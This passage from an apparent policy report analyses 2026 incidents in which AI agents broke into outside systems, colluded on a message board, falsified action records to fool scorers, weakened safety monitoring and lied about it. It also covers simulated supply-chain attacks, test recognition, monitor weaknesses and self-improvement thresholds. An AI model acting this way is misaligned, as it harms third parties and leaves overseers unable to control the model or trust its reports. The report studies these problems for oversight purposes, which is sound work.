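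The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. One is to consider requiring AI companies to report model misbehaviour, as well as cyber incidents, by a deadline. The government will also look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that these commitments created no new duty and set no start date.

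A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have removed most of the 29 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when the evidence sat unread in OpenAI's records. To shorten that delay, a government would have to require companies to search their records, or have someone else search them.

### Similar cases

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October, according to Fortune. Most dated from May or June, before the attack on Hugging Face made the problem public. Other developers had comparable incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access, according to Sibenco. AISI reported an incident in its own cyber tests a few days later. METR's Frontier Risk Report had documented dozens more across all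 the major AI companies. METR has proposed that companies log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, The Decoder reported.

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. The Medicare breach makes that explanation less reassuring, because that agent was doing ordinary research and the published accounts mention no message board or hacking test. In both incidents, agents without the usual safeguards could not get something they were looking for and broke into someone else's system to get it. Those conditions are probably common inside AI companies.

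The published cases cannot show which company's agents misbehave most. OpenAI searched billions of runs, and a company that searches less will find fewer cases. As with the count of AI-assisted attacks, a rise in the number of published cases may only mean that companies have started to search properly.

### Persistence or loss of control

People who study these incidents disagree about what they foreshadow. Some think the agents were over-persistent, meaning they pursued an assigned task past the limits people had set. Others see the incidents as early examples of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

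Most of the evidence about motive supports the first view. As far as the investigators could follow the agents' reasoning, it concerned their score on the test. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that gave deceiving people as its reason for falsifying a record. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they were allowed to reason for longer. OpenAI had also accidentally rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post but had no proper way to do so. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time, and received a positive reward.

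But over-persistence does not explain everything the agents did. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack, even though the agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Some also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, to get information for the others. An agent pursuing only its own score would not do that. Many of these agents thought they had already failed, and OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, so the behaviour may be a side effect of training. It is still much more worrying than one over-persistent agent, because it allowed the group to do things that its members could not have done alone.

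Stopping the agents from the first attack was not enough to contain the problem. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. During that day's attack on OpenAI's systems, agents also obtained credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

Losing track of its agents was a serious failure, but OpenAI could still switch them off once it decided to. Responders began shutting down the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to resist being shut down or to keep themselves running elsewhere.

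The incidents are thus good evidence that agents can escape containment without any goal beyond their task, but weak evidence that they seek power for its own sake. The first finding should still concern a government trying to protect hospitals or ministries, because Hugging Face and Services Australia were no safer for the agents' lack of a further goal.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

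- **Solvable tasks.** If persistence is the whole cause, break-ins should almost disappear when every task has a solution, or when an agent can report that a task is impossible without losing marks. OpenAI has tried something related. When it gave models the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, their tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym fell by more than a hundredfold in some tests. That supports the first explanation, but a hundredfold reduction from 700 agents would still leave seven, and one was enough to break into the Medicare portal.
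- **Use of access that does not help with the task.** Agents that kept such access after passing, or used it to copy themselves or extend their running time, would be strong evidence for the second explanation.
- **Deception of people.** On 20 October, ABC News reported two newer cases in which OpenAI's agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Further cases would count heavily towards the second explanation if weakening the monitoring did nothing to help the agent finish its task.
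- **Concealed reasoning.** The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, which is why investigators could learn so much from it. If later agents began to disguise it, developers would lose their best source of evidence about motive as well as a large part of their monitoring.

The most direct experiment would be to run the internal research model again under different conditions, including an order to stop. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack. Their investigation also did not cover whether the model's agents would have caused worse harm in other circumstances. To find out, a government would have to get OpenAI to restore the model under secure conditions or run the experiment on its successors.

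## British government tests of how models behave

OpenAI had closed off access to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders could still experiment on later models. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI gave the model a hard cyber task and what looked like an open route to the internet, to see what it would do.

This was a test of behaviour, in which a model can either act properly, even if that only means giving up, or act improperly. The testers count how often it acts improperly. In a test of ability, such as Zero Energy, AISI tells a model to take over a network and measures whether it can.

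Misbehaviour is harder to rule out than an ability. If a model fails an ability test many times, even with plenty of computing power, it probably can't do the task. But a model that passes a behaviour test may still misbehave later, because a small change in its instructions or in the difficulty of the task can change what it does. Behaviour tests therefore need many runs in many different situations. AISI has published such tests since at least November 2025, when it reported on three Claude models.

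### Agents act against real people

Some of AISI's most important evidence about how models behave came by accident, from a test of their abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. AISI had left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity.

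In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that were outside their task. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it, and by a narrow margin.

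Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these figures are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so its bad idea may have affected several runs.

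Like OpenAI in its account of Hugging Face, AISI attributes the behaviour to a hard task and persistent agents. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside its limits. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. It is unclear how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

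On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI was much faster than OpenAI had been with the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, but AISI's agents had been active for three days and nobody had been watching the runs as they happened. The government also had the evidence in its own records, so it didn't have to wait for a company to report.

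### The pause

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly and require staff to justify granting it. It would monitor tests as they ran and be able to block an agent that went outside its task. It would also redesign tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its limits, and check that each task could be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that it had made all three changes, with help from the NCSC, and could resume "most evaluation activity".

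The pause had lasted about two months, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in the middle of it, on 3 September. AISI could still safely test the model's behaviour in a simulation, Irregular had measured its cyber ability, and OpenAI had warned that this ability might be at the Critical level. But Britain had not itself measured how far the model could get in a realistic attack. AISI published that measurement, from Zero Energy, on 1 December, about three months after the launch.

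The gap mattered because Irregular's findings were milder than AISI's later ones. A minister who relied on Irregular in September could have concluded that well-defended networks were safe from the model for the time being. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), however, OpenAI at first limited access to selected organisations, which reduced the immediate danger.

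The pause may not explain the whole delay, because AISI may not have finished building Zero Energy before the launch. AISI also needs models to test in its secure facilities. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would give AISI its new models. This would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated world

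AISI ran the behaviour test in a simulation so that GPT-6 Astra could not harm anyone real. Other AI models, mainly Claude Opus 5, generated everything Astra encountered, including the results of its commands, the websites it visited and the replies of the people it contacted. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on, as the Mythos 5 agent had tried to do in July.

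AISI had a model write 100 scenarios, each giving Astra a cyber challenge to solve and a list of the networks it was allowed to attack. The internet was not on the list, but access to it seemed to have been left on. Most scenarios opened with a summary of earlier work, like those that long-running agents write when they run out of room for their full history. According to the summary, everything so far had failed. This let AISI start Astra in the middle of a long and frustrating job without running the earlier part.

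AISI ran each scenario five times, with the cyber classifiers off and a limit of 200 turns. When Astra noticed a mistake in the simulation, the model running it could go back and correct the mistake. AI judges graded the runs, and researchers checked that the grades matched their own judgement.

Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Longer runs might have produced higher rates, because the agent sometimes ran out of turns before reaching that stage. AISI doesn't think its instructions encouraged the attacks.

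AISI then looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which Astra had behaved worst in early testing. Astra made full attacks in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs (8%). Much of the problem therefore came from Astra treating loose instructions as permission, which a company can reduce with little effort. But 8% is still high for an agent that has been told plainly where to stop, even in scenarios chosen for its bad behaviour.

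In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, which the two older models never did. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs Astra treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that no person had written it. Companies that leave agents working overnight could easily create the same situation, and they should set the automatic reply to refuse permission.

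OpenAI reported that in its own tests Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both this and AISI's result can be true, because OpenAI's finding covers many kinds of restriction, while AISI tested one situation, which it chose because earlier models had misbehaved in it. A model can improve on average but get worse in the situation that matters most to a hospital or a software company. AISI's test also included only OpenAI models, so it doesn't show how Astra compares with Mythos 5.

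Britain had some of this evidence before the launch. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the testing took place before the model's public release, and OpenAI's launch documents included results from an early, less realistic version of the test. AISI published its full findings on 28 September, 25 days after the launch, so companies that were already using Astra learned the details late.

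### How far the simulation can be trusted

AISI acknowledges that it tried a limited number of scenarios and looked for only one kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of what Astra did. A separate set of scenarios without the opening summaries produced similar behaviour, so the summaries don't fully explain it. AISI built that set differently, so the rates from the two sets are not comparable.

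The main doubt is whether Astra behaved as it did because it thought it was in a simulation. It often discussed whether parts of its surroundings were simulated, correctly pointed out errors, and sometimes said it was attacking because the environment wasn't real. It seemed to do this more than the older models. Some of the rise from 6% to 29% may therefore be because Astra is better at recognising simulations, but AISI can't tell how much.

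AISI considers the behaviour worrying anyway. Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. In one run, it called a string fake because it counted 63 characters, but the string had the correct 64. Astra may have used the idea that it was in a simulation as an excuse for something it would have done anyway. AISI adds that the attacks broke the rules of the task whether or not the targets were real.

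The attacks that agents made while unsure whether their victims existed are the best reason for concern, because an agent that does this will eventually attack a real person. The people involved in July were real, and AISI still can't tell what its agents believed about them.

### When a model recognises a test

The worry with Astra was that it behaved worse because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Recognising a test can also make a model behave better than it would in use.

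Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of an operator, despite precautions. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of AISI's letter to the prime minister, by November GPT-6.2 Astra recognised 85% of test runs as tests, although the testers had tried to disguise them.

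Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it misbehaves in six runs, a rate of 0.6%. Suppose also that it recognised 850 of the runs as tests and did not misbehave in any of them. The six cases then came from the other 150 runs, a rate of 4%. If the model doesn't mistake real work for a test, 4% is the better guide to how often it will misbehave in real work, and that is nearly seven times the overall rate.

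A perfect score also proves less if the model recognises some of the runs as tests. If a model behaves well in 1,000 runs and takes all of them for real work, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. If it takes only 150 of them for real work, only those runs are informative, and the limit is about 2%. For a company that gives the model 10,000 tasks a day, the upper limit rises from about 30 incidents a day to about 200.

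The example is a worst case, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Testers can look for a change in behaviour by comparing runs in which the model recognised the test with runs in which it didn't. But the two groups may differ in other ways, for instance if the most tempting opportunities to misbehave are also the easiest to recognise as bait.

Bad results are easier to use than good ones. If a model misbehaves in a test it has recognised, the testers still learn that it can behave that way and have an example to study. If it behaves well, that may be only because it recognised the test. OpenAI partly conceded this when it revised its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), six days after the launch. The revision warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should take evaluation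 awareness into account.

### Human review of flagged records

As tests become less reliable, records of what agents do in real work become more important, because those agents have less reason to think they are being tested. Developers own these records and use automatic monitors to flag suspicious ones. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI researchers, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

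People also read very few of the records the monitors flag. According to ai-monitor's summary of the letter of 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that about 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. Monitoring had flagged about 100,000 records, and people had read about 50 of them, or about one in 2,000.

Most flagged records are probably harmless. If 1% were serious, as in the earlier illustration of false alarms, that would be 1,000 of the 100,000, and someone who read 50 at random would have about a 60% chance of seeing no serious ones.

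Reviewers would do better if the monitor put the most serious records first. But they would then almost never read a record that the monitor had wrongly rated as minor, so they would also have to read some records at random to find such mistakes. If they read 50 random records and found nothing serious, up to about 6% of all the flagged records could still be serious, at 95% confidence. With 300 records, the limit would fall to about 1%. Reading 300 records at ten minutes each would take one person little more than a week, though some agents' records are far too long to read that quickly. A government could ask a developer to do this regularly and report the result, without having to see the records.

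## The British warning of November 2026 about AI that builds AI

The count of unread records comes from a letter that AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Burnham on Sunday 29 November 2026. Their main warning was that companies were using AI to build their next models and that human control might not keep pace. AISI cannot test how much of a company's research is done by AI, so most of the evidence of this came from inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

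### The letter and the hearing

On 30 November Burnham read two passages by de Zoete and Burnikell aloud to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of parliamentary select committees. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces both. The first said there was "evidence that this is accelerating development". It called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no people involved. The second warned that if nothing changed, AI might outpace people's "ability to oversee and control" it and cause serious harm, though de Zoete and Burnikell again said they were "highly uncertain".

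The first passage mostly describes the present, and the evidence for it is fairly good. The second is a forecast. Neither gives a date or a probability, so a minister relying on them alone could not tell whether to prepare for next summer or the 2030s.

According to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations when judging another model's behaviour, and 51% when it could also read that model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations sound justified. This bears on the forecast because a company that lets AI do more of its research will probably also rely more on AI to check the results, which makes the weakness more serious as automation grows.

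Burnham used stronger words than the letter did. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records him telling MPs that the prospect of recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes him referring to "a dangerous tipping point". He had read out both expressions of doubt but left them out of his summary. He had also spoken to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, the day before the letter's date, so some of his alarm may have come from them.

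He then had the letter published and announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also set out four principles: people keep control of AI, developers tell governments about risks and incidents, independent experts check the developers, and AI serves the public good. Britain will try to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

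The warning was delivered effectively. It reached the prime minister, who recognised it as a warning and acted within a day. But much of the evidence was older. One of Anthropic's figures had been public since 17 September and METR's main estimate since 5 November. AISI's achievement was to get a head of government to take notice of these figures.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had reached that level by August, up from under 1% in February. According to ai-monitor's summary, "leading" means that the model directs the work and people only supervise. Anthropic calculates the figure itself and decides what counts as a piece of research and how little a person may contribute before the model is "leading".

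The share of research led by AI can rise without people doing any less. Suppose a team does 100 units of research a month, all led by people, and AI agents that are cheap to run then add 35 units that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now leads 35 of 135 units, or 26%, while people still lead 100. Output has risen by 35% at most, and by much less if the extra work wasn't worth much.

The figure's future path is also hard to predict, because almost any curve can fit two observations. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 51% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped (logistic) curve reaches about 92% in February 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that falls between these two projections, with Claude leading the company's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly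 doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But agents presumably took over the easiest work first, and the last tenth may be much harder to automate than the first quarter.

Anthropic also said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). It reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to work out what this implies for a researcher's output, given that coding is only part of the job. In every case, coding agents alone more than doubled that output.

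Kwa's result depends on the assumption that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. This is doubtful because models can produce long code very easily. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling and conclusion.

### OpenAI's count of agent work

According to ai-monitor, OpenAI says its researchers direct nearly six eight-hour days of agent work for every day they work, up from half a day at the start of 2026. Agents complete almost half of several-hour research tasks without human help.

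A twelvefold rise in less than a year is a large change in how people work, but it is weaker evidence of how much more they get done, because it measures effort, not results. The published summary also doesn't make clear whether an agent's hours are the time it spent running or the time a person would have needed, and the two could be very different.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of the six agent-days produce something usable, and that each usable agent-day saves the researcher two hours, or a quarter of a working day. The gain is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 days, so the researcher does 1.75 days of work in a day. If researchers then doubled the number of agents by adding more for tasks that hardly mattered, the count would rise to twelve agent-days, but the real gain would barely change.

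### METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed

The best evidence comes from METR, an outside group that Anthropic let in. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

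METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index estimates how hard each test is and how capable each model is, then puts the results of many tests on one scale. Evaluators can then compare models that never took the same tests.

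Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline.

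The apparent pace of progress also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That argument is much harder to defend when internal models are included. Outsiders could not have seen this in time, because the decisive data points came from models that Anthropic had not released.

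Faster AI progress is not in itself evidence that AI is causing the acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up compared with a straight-line trend from 2023. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

METR's baseline includes months from before and after these models appeared. If half the baseline ran at a pace of 1 and half at 2.5, its average would be 1.75, and continuing at 2.5 would look like a 1.4-fold acceleration. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that guess is right, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate.

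METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI are mostly secret. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can therefore check only some of the evidence behind METR's conclusion, and that evidence makes a weaker case.

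On 27 November, Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR but could not give the committee the unredacted report (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work.

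Salvaggio is suspicious of the exercise. He describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors, and notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's public share sale. Investors may well pay more for a company whose product improves itself. However, Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but also said the overall speedup had plausibly exceeded two. A company trying to impress investors would have had little reason to leave that possibility out of the public version.

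### How 26% can fit with a doubling

Anthropic's 26% seems too small to explain progress at twice the old speed. Suppose a fixed body of research takes one year, and AI does a share p of it s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − p of a year and AI's share takes p/s, so the research goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If AI did its 26% instantly, the speedup would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly.

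The formula leaves out any help AI gives with the other 74%. People who lead a project also use Claude to write code, find errors and run experiments. The table adds this effect.

| Share AI leads | How much faster that share goes | How much faster the rest goes | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Instant | No change | 1.01 |
| 26% | 10 times | No change | 1.31 |
| 26% | Instant | No change | 1.35 |
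| 26% | 10 times | 1.5 times | 1.93 |
| 26% | Instant | 1.48 times | 2.00 |
| 50% | Instant | No change | 2.00 |
| 90% | 10 times | No change | 5.26 |

A modest improvement in human-led work is enough to close the gap, which may be why the share alone is a poor guide to speed.

But the two figures also measure different things. The share is about research work, while METR measured how fast models improve, which also depends on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that research must therefore have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

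The argument starts with two sources of progress, more computing power for training and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

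Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, quadrupling the labour alone only doubles the pace, so a pace two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She calls this very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

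The gap is now much wider. If AI does 26% of research labour instantly, the rest has to go about three times faster for all research labour to go four times faster, and more than seven times faster for it to go ten times faster. Claude may help people that much with work they still officially lead, since it writes most of the code. Computing power or the choice of baseline may also explain more of METR's doubling than Cotra allows.

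The staff's own reports can't settle this. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May, METR (2026) discounted a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for a similar reason, and also because of the survey's small sample and how it framed its questions.

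### Evidence that progress has not sped up

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), published in October. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

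That leaves 12% of changes made without a person. By the same formula, doing those instantly would make coding as a whole only 1.14 times faster, if each change took the same amount of work. DeepMind's finding shows that AI can write most of a company's code without a visible effect on how fast its models improve, so the amount of code AI writes is a poor indicator of acceleration.

The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later gave a different impression when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, a much looser use of the term than AISI's. Things may also have changed between October and late November. Still, a measured index is better evidence than a remark in an interview, and a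 government should ask to see the index again before concluding that DeepMind has accelerated.

DeepMind's result does not necessarily contradict METR's, because the companies may use AI differently. But it is risky to treat Anthropic as typical, given DeepMind's result and METR's lower figure for developers as a whole.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that automated research would transform the world as quickly as some expect. They take the prospect of such research seriously and think capabilities will keep improving fast, but they argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks.

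METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so it may describe only the faster side of that divide. Choosing which research question to pursue is open-ended, and AISI says in its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to follow. This is a good reason to doubt that full automation is close. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because their success is easy to check and an attacker does not need an organisation to change its habits first.

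### Whether acceleration would feed on itself

The larger fear is an intelligence explosion, a term the mathematician Irving John Good introduced in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would leave human intelligence far behind. AISI more cautiously describes a possible feedback loop in which better models help build their successors faster.

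Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose models do all the research, each generation can do twice as much per month as the one before, and the first improvement takes six months. If each further improvement of the same size needs 1.6 times as much research as the last, it takes 80% as long, and the first five take about 20 months instead of the 30 they would take at a constant pace. If each needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, it takes 25% longer, so progress slows even without human delays, and the first five take about 49 months.

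Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The need to run experiments makes the slower case more likely, because experiments require chips and even a model that thinks twice as fast has to wait for the results. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks.

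Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. One year of faster progress isn't enough to show that it does. But informed people have recently underestimated the speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disagreed about how far automation could go, according to the center's *When AI Builds AI*.

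### Thresholds for self-improvement

When a gradual change crosses a threshold, someone is obliged to act. OpenAI defined two thresholds for self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. In November 2026, according to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "High" in this category. Cotra describes the threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

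| Developer | Threshold | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | A model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Either a superhuman AI research scientist exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration | Progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research |

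OpenAI's High rating is a judgement about how useful a model is to the company's own staff. AISI can't reproduce it by testing the model, because the result depends on how OpenAI's researchers work. The rating is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reported figure of nearly six agent-days per researcher. If an agent-day were worth as much as an engineer's day, one per researcher would have met the 2025 definition. So either OpenAI values an agent-day at far less than an engineer's day, or it gave the rating late. The rating also stays at High however much better a model's successors become, until one is rated Critical.

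Anthropic's threshold is an acceleration of 2, but the measurement is too rough to show whether the company has crossed it. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the company's private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The confidence interval on the main index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold. In early November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had.

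With so much uncertainty, acting when the interval first includes two would be better than waiting for the central estimate to exceed two. This would produce some false alarms, but each might require only an extra review.

OpenAI's Critical threshold has the opposite problem, because under its measure of speed the danger can be confirmed only late. Progress has to run at five times the 2024 pace for several months before it counts, and three months at that pace would bring as much progress as fifteen months at the old one. The time between the two companies' thresholds could also be short. If the pace of progress doubled every year, going from twice to five times the old pace would take about 16 months. If it doubled every six months, it would take about eight.

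Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds mostly concern how much AI speeds up research. A threshold based on configuration could instead depend on what a company lets its models do, for example whether a model may change its successor's training without a person's approval.

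Such a rule would be easier for a government to inspect, because an inspector can establish whether a person has to approve a change more easily than whether progress is 1.9 or 2.1 times the old rate. But it could miss a company where people approve everything and understand little of it, so the two kinds of threshold work better together.

### Which indicators would move first

The amount of agent work would probably change first, because it rises as soon as researchers delegate more, and the scores of released models would change last. Unfortunately, the earlier a measure changes, the harder it would generally be for a government to check without the developer's help.

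| Indicator | When it would move | What a government can check without the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent work per researcher | As soon as researchers delegate more | Almost nothing |
| Share of research that AI leads, and code changes made without a person | Once agents can finish such work reliably | Almost nothing |
| Pace of improvement in internal models | Once the research produces better models | Nothing until the company releases them |
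| A company's declaration that it has crossed a threshold | When its managers decide to make one | Only the announcement |
| Pace of improvement in released models | Often months after the internal models | All of it |

A filing to investors is a partial exception, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading them. Anthropic's statement that it might soon meet its threshold was therefore more than publicity, and any government could read it. But the contents of such filings depend on what the company thinks investors need to know, and a private company may not have to make them.

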